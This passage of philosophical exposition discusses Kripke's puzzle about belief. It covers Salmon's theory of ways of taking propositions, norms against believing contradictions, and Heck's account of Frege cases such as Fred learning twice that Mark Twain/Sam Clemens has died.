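Rinner constructs a new case to show that this answer fails and that Salmon's kind of Russellian has to give up the constraint. In *The multiple relation theory and Schiffer's puzzle* (2020), Rinner takes up the puzzle for theories like Moltmann's, which have no propositions for Jane to mistake. But the objection to Salmon depends on a theory of reports on which "Ralph believes that George Eliot was a man" relates Ralph only to a coarse content. Rinner exempts theories on which such reports also involve modes of presentation. A coarse-grained theorist who accepts one of these can keep the constraint, and Pierre, who doesn't know that Londres is London, easily satisfies it.

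### Can people always detect their own contradictions?

In the early 1990s Boghossian and Ruth Millikan argued that cases like Pierre's follow from externalism, the view that what people think depends partly on the world outside them. If Pierre's thoughts get their content from the city they are about, he may not be able to tell by reflection alone that they are about the same city.

Boghossian distinguishes between being able to tell by introspection that two of one's thoughts use the same concept and being able to tell that they use different concepts. If a concept is just the man it refers to, Peter can't tell that his two Paderewski thoughts use the same one. His error is a missed identity, treating one thing as two. Someone can also make the opposite error, a false merge, by treating two things as one. In Boghossian's example, a man is secretly moved to Twin Earth, where the liquid called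 "water" is a different substance. After some time there, he reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti once floated on water, and that Pavarotti therefore once got wet. The first premise may be about the Twin Earth liquid, while his memory of Pavarotti is about water. The argument would then be invalid, and he couldn't discover this by introspection. Some externalists deny that the man would keep both concepts, but the Paderewski case doesn't depend on whether he would.

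This matters because theories of rationality are supposed to separate people who lack information from people who mishandle the information they have. If finding a contradiction can require a trip to the library, the line becomes blurred. The result is a trilemma, because Pierre's case rules out holding all of these claims together:

- Rationality forbids believing a content and its negation.
- Whether people's beliefs are rational depends only on what they can tell by reflection.
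- Contents depend on the outside world in such a way that Pierre's beliefs contradict each other.

Fregeans usually reject the claim that Pierre's beliefs contradict each other. According to Boghossian, Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria accept that rationality can be a matter of luck and that the unlucky thinker is not fully rational. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye instead allow that a rational person can hold contradictory beliefs, arguing that Peter is rational because he reasonably believes that his thoughts do not contradict each other. Boghossian objects that many thinkers have no beliefs about their own concepts. Peter's belief that his thoughts are consistent would also have to be rational, which on the same account might require another belief, and so on. Sainsbury and Tye replied that Peter need only *treat* the concepts as different, but Boghossian doubts that this is enough. A merely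 careless thinker can also treat contradictory thoughts as consistent, as a television pundit did when he announced that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him.

We often blame people for not knowing things they could have found out, even if reflection alone wouldn't have revealed their mistake. A visitor who drives on the right in Britain can't discover the rule by introspection, but could easily have looked it up. Similarly, Pierre could have looked up "Londres" in a French atlas and "London" in an English one. This is an objection to the argument that rationality should depend only on reflection because we criticise people for being irrational, and it seems unfair to criticise them for something they couldn't detect.

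One could also argue, more boldly, that if reflection could always reveal irrationality, nobody could be blamed for it. People who knew that a belief would be irrational would see sufficient reason not to form it, and people with such access could hardly fail to know. The natural reply is that they might not have checked, just as people get long sums wrong through carelessness. But unlike checking a sum, searching one's beliefs for hidden conflicts has no clear end, so even a careful search may miss some. This answer works less well against Boghossian, who requires only that people be able to compare simple thoughts they are having at the time. The pundit could have done that, and he seems blameworthy for not doing it. The atlas example is enough to refute the supposed link between blame and reflection, but the bolder conclusion is doubtful.

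*Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* argues instead that Pierre is at fault for jumping to conclusions on thin evidence. But his evidence is as good as that of his friends in France, who think London is pretty, and his neighbours, who don't. They may all be too hasty, but the story doesn't depend on haste, since Pierre could have weighed a great deal of evidence under each name.

### One ship, two windows

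Other norms of rationality face the same problem. In one of Kripke's variations, a more cautious Pierre says in French that if New York is pretty, so is London, and later says in English that London is not pretty. By ordinary logic, he should infer that New York is not pretty. But he would commit a fallacy by drawing that conclusion as long as he thinks that Londres and London may be different cities. In *Contradictory Belief and Epistemic Closure Principles*, Frances (1999) argues that Kripke's puzzle also refutes principles according to which rational people can extend their knowledge to what they know follows from it.

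Another example is epistemic akrasia, which includes believing something while also believing that it is irrational to believe it. Many philosophers hold that this is always irrational. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) describes a visitor to a castle who sees a ship through a clear window and believes that it is beautiful. The visitor also looks through an occluded window elsewhere in the castle, can make out only that the indistinct shape outside is a ship, and concludes that one ought not to believe that this ship is beautiful. Both windows look out on the same ship. On a coarse-grained account, the visitor believes something and also believes that one ought not to believe it, but has responded sensibly to what could be seen through each window.

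Hawthorne and colleagues say that defenders of the norm must either adopt finer-grained contents or restrict the norm to cases where the thinker takes the proposition the same way throughout. The example doesn't depend on names or translation, so a theory of how names work won't resolve it.

They also doubt that finer contents would make every conflict detectable, because people can be wrong about what they believe. Someone might read Plato and conclude that knowledge excludes belief. They know that their spouse is a good person, so they infer that they ought not to believe it. If knowledge requires belief, they do believe it, and so they are akratic without thinking of anyone in two ways. Fregeans can account for Pierre, but this case suggests that even on their view, reflection won't always reveal a conflict.

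### Could both of Pierre's beliefs be satisfied?

Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, propose a general test for whether someone's attitudes fit together. A belief is satisfied if it represents the world as it is, and an intention is satisfied if the person carries it out. They call a partial description of someone's mental states at a time a psychological profile, which can include the fact that the person lacks a certain belief. A profile is coherent just in case, and because, there is a logically possible world where:

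1. every state in the profile is satisfied; and
2. the profile is still a correct description of the person's psychology.

With coarse contents, Pierre fails this test because there is no possible world where London is both pretty and not pretty. The definition makes no exception for people who don't know they are thinking of one city. With fine contents, whether he passes depends on what "logically possible" means. Londres could not have been a different city from London, so Pierre passes only if the possible worlds include ones that logic alone doesn't rule out but that could never have been actual.

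Fullhart and Martinez's definition doesn't require people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, since those beliefs can be true even if the person never draws the conclusion. But under the definition, someone who doesn't draw the conclusion is incoherent if they care about it, meaning they want to believe it if and only if it is true. So if the cautious Pierre wants to be right about whether New York is unattractive, coarse contents make him incoherent for not drawing an inference that he would be wrong to draw.

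Fullhart and Martinez report a rival test from Alex Worsnip, under which attitudes are incoherent only if anyone fully aware of holding them would be disposed to give one up. Pierre's beliefs are not incoherent by this test, because he can know that he has each of them and feel no pressure to give up either. Worsnip does exclude people whose minds are fragmented, and someone might say that Pierre's is, but then the test would depend on an account of what keeps the two beliefs apart. Joint satisfiability describes a real defect in Pierre's beliefs, since they can't both be true, but it does not explain why he seems to have reasoned well.

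### Believing something and its negation

The most direct reply is to accept that Pierre has contradictory beliefs but deny that this makes him irrational. Salmon defends this reply by appealing to definitions in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*. A normal French speaker takes "Londres est jolie" to mean what it means in French, that London is pretty. To assent sincerely to a sentence is to express one's belief in what one takes it to mean. Pierre sincerely assents to the French sentence, so he believes that London is pretty, and by the same reasoning in English he believes that it is not. To avoid this result, Kripke has to insist that a rational person never has contradictory beliefs, which Salmon considers more speculative than anything else in the argument. This is a strong reply to Kripke, but it has less force against a Fregean who denies that all French speakers attach the same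 thought to "Londres est jolie".

We can say that Pierre has contradictory beliefs without contradicting ourselves. But Kripke also considers a stronger disquotational principle, on which a speaker who isn't hiding anything will assent to a sentence if *and only if* he believes what it says. Pierre won't assent to "London is pretty", so on this principle he doesn't believe that London is pretty. Yet his assent to the French translation shows that he does. Salmon rejects the stronger principle. He holds that Pierre has the belief but doesn't recognise it when it is put in English, so Pierre is mistaken about himself if he denies having it. Bjørdal similarly requires only that a believer be disposed to assent to *some* sentence that expresses the proposition.

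How much of the ban on believing contradictions survives depends on why we don't blame Pierre. Salmon says that believing contradictions normally violates even very lenient norms, but that Pierre's circumstances completely excuse him. On this view the ban still applies to Pierre, and he has broken it without being to blame. That fits the fact that one of his beliefs must be false. But it also means that a perfectly careful person can break the ban and have no way of knowing, and the excuse seems weaker if Pierre had an atlas he could have checked.

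The alternative is to narrow the ban so that Pierre doesn't break it. Frege's constraint already implies a narrower ban, under which a rational person can believe and disbelieve the same thing of an object only if they think of it in two ways without recognising that both present the same object. A Londoner who knowingly calls the same city pretty and not pretty breaks this ban, but Pierre doesn't. Contents can also stay coarse, provided that something else in Pierre's mind separates his two beliefs. Salmon's own repair relies on ways of taking a proposition, and some such difference must also explain why Pierre might save up for a holiday in Londres when he already lives in London.

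## Can a richer belief relation restore rationality?

In *Being of Two Minds*, Salmon (1995) looks at how Pierre takes the proposition that London is pretty, in order to separate his two beliefs about London while leaving their contents coarse. Pierre takes the proposition one way when he hears it in French and another when he hears it in English, and he doesn't realise that it is the same proposition. Salmon uses this idea to build a new set of definitions and a new rule of rationality.

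### Belief, disbelief and doubt

Salmon starts with some simple definitions. If *A* is a person, *p* is a proposition and ¬*p* is its negation, then:

- *A* disbelieves *p* if *A* believes ¬*p*.
- *A* suspends judgment about *p* if *A* neither believes nor disbelieves *p*.
- *A* doubts *p* if *A* either disbelieves *p* or suspends judgment about it.

"Doubt" is broader here than in ordinary English, because it covers people who have no opinion. "Suspension" is broader too, because it covers someone who has never heard of Orwell and so neither believes nor disbelieves that he was born in India. That person hasn't really suspended judgment about it. Jane Friedman's *Suspended Judgment* makes this kind of objection, arguing that an agnostic must have some attitude and not merely lack two beliefs. Salmon knows that his definition is too broad, but says that extra conditions would make little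 difference to his argument.

He then adds a postulate that he calls Consistency, in which ∧ means "and":

¬(*A* believes *p* ∧ *A* disbelieves *p*)

Given Consistency, doubting something is the same as not believing it. People who don't believe *p* either disbelieve it or suspend judgment, so they doubt it. People who doubt *p* don't believe it, because suspending judgment excludes belief by definition and Consistency rules out believing what one disbelieves. Without Consistency, people could doubt something they believe, but only by also disbelieving it.

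Pierre breaks Consistency, as did an earlier example from W. V. Quine in the 1950s. Quine's Ralph thinks that a man in a brown hat is a spy. He doesn't recognise the man as Ortcutt, whom he believes not to be a spy. Quine refused to say that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, but Salmon accepts that Ralph both believes and disbelieves it. Dropping Consistency and keeping the definitions might seem enough.

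### Pierre learns Italian

Salmon extends Kripke's story to show that this is not enough. Pierre picks up Italian as he did English, without translating, and comes to think that "Londra" names a third city. When someone asks him "Londra è graziosa?", he says he has no opinion. If his French answer shows that he believes London is pretty and his English answer shows that he disbelieves it, then his Italian answer shows that he suspends judgment about it.

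By the simple definition, however, he can suspend judgment only if he doesn't believe that London is pretty. So he both believes and doesn't believe it. This is worse than the original problem, because the contradiction is now in our description of Pierre and not just in his beliefs. Dropping Consistency doesn't help, since the contradiction follows from the definition of suspension alone.

*A Russellian account of suspended judgment* (2017) treats suspended judgment as a separate attitude that can't be explained in terms of belief. It is then logically possible to believe a proposition and suspend judgment about it at the same time. This solution is simpler than Salmon's, but it doesn't explain how a *rational* person can have both attitudes to one proposition. Its defenders still need something in Pierre's mind that keeps the two attitudes apart.

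### Adding ways of taking a proposition

Salmon's proposal is that belief rests on a relation between three things, which he calls BEL. BEL(*A*, *p*, *x*) holds when *A* is disposed to assent inwardly to *p*, taking it in way *x*. He doesn't insist on the exact wording. What matters is that someone can assent to a proposition taken in one way and not assent to it taken in another. He then defines belief, with (∃*x*) meaning "there is some *x* such that":

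*A* believes *p* = (∃*x*)[*A* takes *p* in way *x* ∧ BEL(*A*, *p*, *x*)]

People therefore believe a proposition if they assent to it when they think of it in at least one way. Disbelieving a proposition still means believing its negation.

There are now two places to put a "not". If we put it in front of the whole formula, we get failure to believe, which means that there is no way of taking *p* in which *A* assents to it. If we put it directly in front of BEL, we get what Salmon calls withheld belief:

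*A* withholds belief from *p* = (∃*x*)[*A* takes *p* in way *x* ∧ ¬BEL(*A*, *p*, *x*)]

Someone can both believe a proposition and withhold belief from it. Blair's childhood friend assents to the proposition that this man was born in India when it is expressed using the name "Eric Blair", but not when it is expressed using "George Orwell".

It is tempting to define suspended judgment as withholding belief from both *p* and ¬*p*. But Pierre does this even before he learns Italian. He withholds belief from the proposition that London is pretty when he takes it in the English way, and from its negation when he takes that in the French way, yet he has made up his mind in both languages. To suspend judgment, he would have to withhold belief from both while taking the matter in a single way. Salmon's new definition therefore uses a function, Neg, that links ways of taking a proposition to ways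 of taking its negation:

*A* suspends judgment about *p* if, for some *x*:

- *A* takes *p* in way *x* and ¬*p* in way Neg(*x*); and
- neither BEL(*A*, *p*, *x*) nor BEL(*A*, ¬*p*, Neg(*x*)) holds.

If *x* is how Pierre takes the proposition when he hears "Londres est jolie", then Neg(*x*) is how he takes its negation when he hears "Londres n'est pas jolie". He thinks of the city in the same way both times.

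Salmon assumes that each way of taking a proposition has one corresponding way of taking its negation. This isn't obvious. "Il est faux que Londres soit jolie" ("It is false that London is pretty") also expresses the negation, and a confused speaker might accept one French negation but not the other. Unless something settles which one goes with Neg(*x*), it is unclear whether the speaker has suspended judgment.

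### A narrower ban on contradiction

Salmon replaces Consistency with a postulate that he calls Rationality:

¬[BEL(*A*, *p*, *x*) ∧ BEL(*A*, ¬*p*, Neg(*x*))]

A rational person doesn't assent to both a proposition and its negation while taking them in corresponding ways. Let *p* be the proposition that London is pretty, and let *f*, *e* and *i* be the ways Pierre takes it in French, English and Italian.

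| Sentence put to Pierre | His response | Way of taking *p* | Does he assent to *p*, taken this way? | Does he assent to ¬*p*, taken in the corresponding way? | Resulting attitude to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Londres est jolie | Yes | *f* | Yes | No | Belief |
| London is pretty | No | *e* | No | Yes | Disbelief |
| Londra è graziosa | No opinion | *i* | No | No | Suspended judgment |

Pierre assents in French to *p* taken in way *f*. Assenting to a proposition taken in one way is enough for believing it, so he believes *p*. He doesn't assent to ¬*p* taken in way Neg(*f*), so he meets the new norm here.

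In English, he assents to ¬*p* taken in way Neg(*e*), so he believes ¬*p* and therefore disbelieves *p*. He doesn't assent to *p* taken in way *e*, so he meets the norm here too.

In Italian, he assents neither to *p* taken in way *i* nor to ¬*p* taken in way Neg(*i*). He therefore suspends judgment under the new definition, and he can't break the norm because he hasn't assented to anything.

Pierre would break the norm only if he assented to both *p* and ¬*p* in the same row. He breaks the old postulate, Consistency, because it does not distinguish between ways of taking *p*, so his French "yes" and his English "no" count as contradictory.

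The new norm also changes doubt, because everyone who doubts *p* now withholds belief from it, whether they suspend judgment or disbelieve *p*. Suspending judgment involves withholding belief by definition. The case of disbelief follows from two of Salmon's assumptions and the new norm, Rationality. Salmon assumes that anyone who takes *p* in way *x* takes ¬*p* in way Neg(*x*), and vice versa. He also assumes that every way of taking a negation is Neg(*y*) for some *y*. So if *A* disbelieves *p*, then *A* assents to ¬*p* taken in some way Neg(*y*), and also takes *p* in way *y*. By Rationality, *A* doesn't assent to *p* taken in way *y*, and so withholds belief from it.

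The reverse also holds. If *A* withholds belief from *p* taken in way *x*, then *A* either assents to ¬*p* taken in way Neg(*x*), and so disbelieves *p*, or doesn't, and so suspends judgment. Doubting is therefore the same as withholding belief, which is compatible with believing. For example, Pierre doubts in both English and Italian that London is pretty, but he still believes it.

*An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (Flamini 2024) reports that suspending judgment is widely thought to put a person in a neutral state. Pierre is not neutral about whether London is pretty, since he firmly believes both that it is and that it isn't. A defender of Salmon has to say that someone who suspends judgment is neutral about a proposition only as taken in a particular way.

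### Conflicts across two ways

Rationality applies to *p* and ¬*p* only when someone takes them in corresponding ways, so it doesn't forbid conflicts like the one between Pierre's French and English beliefs. *Illogical Belief* (Salmon 1989) explains why it shouldn't, in reply to Kripke. Kripke argued roughly as follows. Pierre is a logician, so he knows that the proposition that London is pretty contradicts the proposition that it is not. If he believed both, he could notice that he did, and so could see that his beliefs were contradictory, which he plainly can't.

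Salmon accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows. Pierre sees the contradiction when he takes both propositions in the English way, but he must take the first one in the French way to know that he believes it. To combine these pieces of knowledge, he would have to recognise that they concern the same proposition.

Salmon says that the argument tacitly relies on the principle that rational people can infer the simple consequences of their beliefs, and that Pierre is a counterexample to this principle. His replacement principle refers to sentences as well as propositions. If someone assents to a proposition as one sentence presents it, and a second sentence follows from the first by logical form alone, they have good reason either to assent to what the second sentence presents or to give up the original belief. The cautious Pierre believes that if New York is pretty, so is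 Londres, and that London is not pretty. The new principle doesn't require him to conclude that New York is not pretty, because "Londres" and "London" are different names and so the conclusion doesn't follow by logical form alone.

Salmon accepts that Pierre can believe a contradiction in a single thought. If Pierre mixes his languages and says "Londres is pretty but London is not", he believes that London is pretty and London is not pretty, but not that London has the property of being both pretty and not pretty. Similarly, he may believe that Londres is prettier than London without believing that London is prettier than itself. A coarse-grained theorist can draw this distinction because being prettier than itself is a different property from being prettier than London.

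The norm is too lenient in another case. Suppose that Pierre learns that Londres is London but keeps saying yes in French and no in English. He is now irrational, but if he still takes the proposition in two ways, every entry in the table stays the same and he still satisfies Rationality. Frege's constraint, in Schiffer's version, rules this out because it makes an exception only for people who don't recognise that they are thinking of one object. The natural remedy is to forbid conflicts across any ways that the thinker recognises as ways of taking the same proposition. Salmon already accepts a similar constraint, so he could easily add this one.

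In *Believing without modes of presentation*, Bonardi (2012) argues that rational people can break even this rule. Bonardi starts from David Braun and Jennifer Saul's observation that many people who know that Superman is Clark Kent still judge it true that Superman leaps more tall buildings than Clark Kent. They might similarly judge that Superman flies and that Clark doesn't. This is weak evidence against the rule, though, because Braun and Saul claim only that people make such judgments at first. Someone who withdraws a judgment when reminded that there is only one man has probably made a slip.

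### Ways of taking in belief reports

On Salmon's account, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true if Pierre assents to the proposition in some way or other. Two related theories use BEL but hold that a belief report also specifies the way in which the believer assents.

Salmon calls one of them the "double-dipper" theory, because the words after "that" specify both a proposition and the way in which the believer takes it when those words present it. "Jones believes that Hesperus appears at dusk" can then be true while "Jones believes that Phosphorus appears at dusk" is false, even though both specify the same coarse proposition. Salmon thinks that Alonzo Church's argument from translation refutes this theory. If the report concerns an English sentence, then a good French translation, which uses a French sentence instead, will not mean the same thing.

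On the hidden-indexical theory, which Schiffer proposed and Mark Crimmins and John Perry developed, the conversation supplies the way of believing, as if the speaker had added "in *that* way" and pointed to one. This theory also covers reports such as "Pierre believes what Jean-Paul said". The double-dipper theory can't, because these reports contain no sentence stating what is believed.

Salmon objects that, on the hidden-indexical theory, the truth of a belief report can change when the believer's mind doesn't. Suppose people are discussing how living in a slum affects someone's view of a city. One of them wrongly thinks Pierre would say yes to "London is pretty" and tells the others, "Pierre believes that London is pretty." On the theory, this report is false, but the same words would be true in a conversation about what Pierre learned in France. Salmon thinks the speaker has said something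 true by luck. He compares the speaker to someone who says "I met a man this afternoon" while thinking of a man they actually met that morning. If they also met another man in the afternoon and forgot about it, the sentence is still true.

His main objection concerns this argument:

1. Pierre believes everything Jean-Paul says about London.
2. Jean-Paul says that London is pretty.
3. So Pierre believes that London is pretty.

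The argument seems valid, but its premises contain no information about how Pierre takes the proposition, so a conclusion that specified a way of taking it would go beyond them. Schiffer had cited arguments like this in *support* of the hidden-indexical theory, because they suggest that "that London is pretty" stands for a proposition. The objection is convincing if every report has to specify one way. It is less convincing against the flexible version that Crimmins and Perry defend, on which some reports specify only a kind of way and a few specify none. They could say that this conclusion specifies none. Salmon replies that this comes close to making "believes" ambiguous.

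If the report "Blair's friend believes that Orwell was born in India" is true, Salmon has to explain why people deny it. He says that people use such reports to convey how the believer takes the proposition, and then mistake what they convey for what the words mean. In the same way, "Jane became pregnant and she got married" suggests an order of events that "and" doesn't literally express.

Heck finds this combination of views barely coherent. Suppose the friend reads a biography of Orwell and starts answering yes to both questions. We would naturally say the friend has come to believe that Orwell was born in India. On Salmon's account this is false, because the friend believed it all along. Salmon can reply that the sentence still conveys something true. But we would also say the friend added Orwell to a list of writers born in India *because* they had come to believe this, and Heck doubts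 that a "because" statement can be true if what follows "because" is false.

This is a serious objection to Salmon's theory of reports but not to BEL, since the friend has plainly come to assent to the proposition in a new way. A coarse-grained theorist who prefers the hidden-indexical theory can say so in ordinary words.

### Are ways of taking contents in disguise?

Heck asks why, if belief depends on both a coarse proposition and a way of taking it, we shouldn't count both as the content. Heck adds that the same approach might seem to rescue the absurd view that there are only two things to believe, the true and the false, since we could say that everyone believes both but takes them in different ways. Heck calls some three-place theories, including Salmon's, "crypto-Fregean", meaning they are versions of Frege's view and not alternatives to it.

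Heck also argues that a theory of inference needs a way of thinking of each object a belief is about, rather than a way of taking the whole proposition. Suppose someone believes that Mark Twain was taller than George Orwell and that Orwell was taller than Joyce Carol Oates. To infer that Twain was taller than Oates, this person must think of Orwell in the same way both times. How they think of Twain and Oates affects which belief they end up with, but not whether they can draw an inference. Salmon allows for ways of taking objects as well as propositions. But once each object is paired with a way of thinking of it, the result looks very much like the fine-grained contents of Schiffer and Recanati, which pair each object with a mode of presentation.

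Salmon replies that belief is a relation between two things, a person and a proposition. His definition requires only that the person take the proposition in some way or other. Similarly, "having travelled to" is a relation between a person and a city, even though everyone who has been to Paris went by some route. This is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a follower of Frege can define the same relation by saying that someone bears it to a coarse proposition if they believe some fine-grained content that determines that proposition. Both sides then have a two-place relation to coarse propositions and a finer-grained relation underlying it, and they disagree about which of these is belief.

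His better reply is that fine-grained contents don't remove the need for ways of taking. Sasha learns the words "ketchup" and "catsup" from labels on bottles. He happens to see people eat "catsup" with eggs at breakfast and "ketchup" with hamburgers at lunch, so he concludes that they are different sauces and believes that ketchup is a sandwich condiment and that catsup is not. But the words are perfect synonyms, so it is hard to say that they express different senses.

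Salmon says a follower of Frege could handle this with "indirect senses", the special senses that Frege thought words take on inside belief reports. Two sentences could then express the same thought but present it differently. Salmon finds indirect senses implausible, and thinks Frege would instead have said that Pierre attaches his own private senses to "London" and "Londres". But that answer is much less plausible for "ketchup".

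Heck reaches a similar conclusion about logical words. A language could have two words for "or" that follow exactly the same rules. On Christopher Peacocke's Fregean theory, those rules fix the concept, so both words express the same concept. Someone could still accept a sentence with one word but not the same sentence with the other, until they worked out a short proof that the two are equivalent. Heck thinks a Fregean could avoid this only by making every inferential connection of a belief part of its content, and then people would almost never believe the same thing.

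If even fine-grained contents have to be taken in some way, then some ways of taking a content are not themselves contents. This removes the main reason for assuming that Pierre's two ways of thinking of London must be part of the content of his beliefs, though it doesn't show that they lie outside it.

Salmon's ways of taking also differ from Frege's senses in that they needn't determine what a thought is about. Two physically identical people could meet different but similar objects and take them in the same way. But Heck points out that some of Frege's followers, such as Gareth Evans, also doubt that a way of thinking determines its object.

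### One name, two ways

In the table, each of Pierre's ways of taking the proposition has its own sentence, so they are easy to tell apart. Kripke's Paderewski case involves only one name and one language, so we can't tell the ways apart by their sentences. Peter thinks that the pianist and the statesman are two men. He says "Paderewski has musical talent" when he means the pianist and "Paderewski has no musical talent" when he means the statesman. Salmon admits that a sentence doesn't always fix a single way of taking a proposition, and that this case forces him to weaken his principle about inference further.

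Bonardi shows that the Paderewski case needs only three assumptions: the disquotational principle, the ban on believing contradictions and the rule that a conjunction is true if both its parts are. Bonardi agrees with Salmon that the ban has to change, because rejecting the disquotational principle instead has two problems. If we reject that principle, we can say that it is neither true nor false that Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent, and the same for the opposite belief. But it then stops being true that Peter believes that the pianist has talent as soon as he hears of the statesman, although he hasn't changed his mind about the pianist. We also still have to explain how a rational person can be both in the state of mind that leads Peter to say that Paderewski has talent and in the one that leads him to say that he has none, even if we refuse to call these states beliefs.

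The new norm excuses Peter only if he takes the proposition in two ways. Bonardi suggests that the two ways correspond to the phrases "the pianist Paderewski" and "the politician Paderewski". That works in this version of the story, but Peter could have forgotten everything about each supposed man except that he was a famous Pole.

Salmon gives a more general answer. He defines ways of taking a proposition so that a fully rational person with conflicting attitudes always takes the propositions in different ways. So if Peter is fully rational, he takes the proposition in two ways. This always gives the right result, but we then can't use the norm to find out *whether* someone is rational. Suppose a stranger says that Paderewski had talent and a minute later says that he had none. The stranger may have taken one proposition in two ways, or may have taken it in one way and been careless. We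 need to know which before we can apply the norm, and we can learn this from the definition only if we already know that the stranger is rational.

Other evidence can help, such as whether the stranger says, when asked, that the pianist and the statesman were the same man, or whether the stranger concludes that some statesman was musical. Salmon doesn't say which evidence of this kind would settle the matter, and he concedes that his account of ways of taking is too vague to be a fully developed theory.

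### A hurried student and a symmetrical universe

Bonardi argues that no account of ways of taking will cover every case, and gives examples of people who seem rational although they believe and disbelieve the same thing in the *same* way. Sam, a student, is late in preparing for a history exam and reads several books too quickly to organise what he learns. He reads in one that Napoleon was defeated at the Battle of Leipzig and in another, because of a misprint, that he was not. He comes to believe both. He knows that both books are about the same Napoleon and the same battle, so he breaks Salmon's norm.

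Bonardi thinks that Sam is rational because his two beliefs belong to different "subsystems" of his mind, an idea from Donald Davidson. Two beliefs are in different subsystems if the person isn't disposed to infer their conjunction from them. But it is at least as natural to say that Sam has made an excusable mistake. If he thought about both beliefs at once, he would see by logic alone that one was false, whereas Pierre could think about his for years without finding the problem. So a norm that Sam breaks and Pierre doesn't seems to separate the two cases correctly.

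Susan's case, which Bonardi takes from Kit Fine, is harder. Susan is at the centre of a perfectly symmetrical universe and sees what she takes to be two men called Bruce, one in each half, though there is only one. She would say the same things about both, and she doesn't think of them as being on the left and on the right. She believes that Bruce is Bruce, since each man is himself, but she also believes that Bruce is not Bruce. She hasn't been careless, and she can't discover her mistake by logic. No description, image or name distinguishes one way of thinking of Bruce from the other.

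By Salmon's definition, Susan takes Bruce in two ways simply because she thinks he is two men. These ways could be two mental representations with exactly the same features. Their features then wouldn't help explain why she is rational. The explanation would be only that she has two representations and doesn't treat them as standing for one man.

Bonardi bases a norm on this last point. A rational person doesn't believe both that *a* is *F* and that *a* is not *F* if the two beliefs belong to the same subsystem and the person treats them as ascribing the same property to the same thing. Susan can believe that Bruce is not Bruce without violating this norm because she doesn't coordinate her two thoughts of him. Coordination is a relation between thoughts, so her two thoughts can be uncoordinated even if they are otherwise alike.

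## Can two beliefs with the same content still be different beliefs?

Susan has two thoughts of Bruce even though no feature distinguishes them. Heck argues that we need to count ordinary beliefs the same way, because otherwise we can't explain why a piece of news upsets someone.

### Fred hears the news twice

Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books, but the news doesn't affect him personally. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died. Sam was Fred's neighbour. Fred was very fond of him and is deeply upset. He doesn't know that "Mark Twain" was Samuel Clemens's pen-name.

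The natural explanation of Fred's grief is that he has just come to believe that Sam Clemens has died. On the purest coarse-grained account, where believing is just a relation between a person and a coarse content, this explanation is false, because Fred already believed that content after reading the obituary. If he had skipped the paper that morning, everyone would agree that the grocer gave him a new belief and that this belief upset him. Heck finds it baffling that reading an obituary should change that.

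A defender of the pure account might look for some other belief that Fred gains from the grocer. Heck considers three candidates, two of them adapted from what the philosophers David Braun and Scott Soames have written about belief reports:

- Fred comes to believe that his eccentric neighbour has died (Braun).
- He comes to believe that the person named "Sam Clemens" has died.
- He comes to believe, in a single thought, that Clemens has died and was his neighbour, having previously believed these things only separately (Soames).

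All three contents are new to Fred, even by the coarse-grained standard. But we can ask why he didn't have each belief as soon as he read the obituary, since on the pure account he already believed that Clemens had died, that Clemens was his neighbour and that Clemens was called "Sam Clemens". Fred could know from the obituary that Twain had died and still wonder whether Clemens had died too. We can't explain this by saying that people often fail to draw conclusions from their beliefs, because Fred would be irrational if he concluded from the obituary that his neighbour was dead.

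Scientific discoveries raise the same problem. Suppose an ancient astronomer calculates where Hesperus will be on a certain night, then separately calculates where Phosphorus will be, and realises from the match that they are one planet. On the pure account, the astronomer already knew after the first calculation where Phosphorus would be, and so learned nothing from the second.

### Are Frege cases just exceptions?

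In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), the philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that coarse-grained psychological laws fail in cases like Fred's but denied that this refutes them. Psychological laws have exceptions because psychological processes depend on the brain, where things can go wrong. He proposed that Frege cases are among these exceptions and argued that people have mechanisms that keep such cases rare.

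Heck doubts that such cases are rare. Someone sitting in Harvard Square sees many people walk by, and some may be colleagues the observer knows by name but not by sight. Whenever Heck gave a talk on the subject, the audience included strangers whose work Heck had read.

Heck's more serious objection concerns recognition. When Heck realised that the cat outside the study window was Joe, this involved two ways of thinking of Joe. That would have been true even if Heck had recognised him at once, since Heck could still have wondered whether that cat was really Joe. If psychology can't explain Frege cases, it can't explain recognition either, and people recognise things constantly. This seems decisive against the idea that people in Frege cases fall outside psychology, and Fodor has told Heck that he no longer holds his view. But the objection leaves open a narrower claim, that Frege cases are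 exceptions to some psychological laws while other laws still apply to the people in them.

### A new belief with an old content

Heck concludes that Fred gains a new belief from the grocer, and that the pure account is therefore false. But a new belief doesn't need new content. On Heck's view, Fred now has two beliefs with the content ⟨Clemens, having died⟩, and we explain his grief by how each one relates to his other beliefs.

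Fred has long had a belief with the content ⟨Clemens, being Fred's neighbour⟩. The belief he got from the grocer is "formally related" to it, so he can infer that his neighbour has died, but the belief he got from the paper is not formally related to it. In Heck's version of coordination, two beliefs are formally related when an inference can rely on their being about the same thing without an extra premise that they are.

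Some such relation must exist, because otherwise no one could make an inference of this kind. Suppose Fred needed the premise that Clemens is Clemens before he could combine "Clemens has died" with "Clemens is my neighbour". He would then need another premise to connect that one with the other two, and so on without end.

Even bad reasoning depends on formal relations. The argument "If Clemens has died, Martha is upset. Martha is upset. So Clemens has died" is a fallacy, but we can see how someone might fall for it. If we change only the first "Clemens" to "Twain", Fred would have to be seriously confused to reason that way.

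A follower of Frege would explain the relations between Fred's beliefs by their senses. Heck replies that this explanation depends only on whether two senses are the same or different. If we swapped the senses that Fred attaches to "Twain" and "Clemens", the explanation would still work. So a theorist who can explain these relations another way doesn't need senses.

People may think in an inner language, which philosophers call Mentalese, and Fred may have two Mentalese names for Clemens. Heck is inclined to believe this but does not use it to explain Fred's grief. A law about Fred's Mentalese names would probably apply only to Fred, but a law about formal relations can apply to anyone who believes that a man has died and that he is their neighbour, as long as the two beliefs are formally related.

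The same approach cannot rescue the view that there are only two things to believe, the true and the false. Formal relations hold between parts of contents, as when Clemens is part of both ⟨Clemens, having died⟩ and ⟨Clemens, being Fred's neighbour⟩, and the true and the false have no parts. Heck raises the same difficulty for theories that treat contents as sets of possible worlds.

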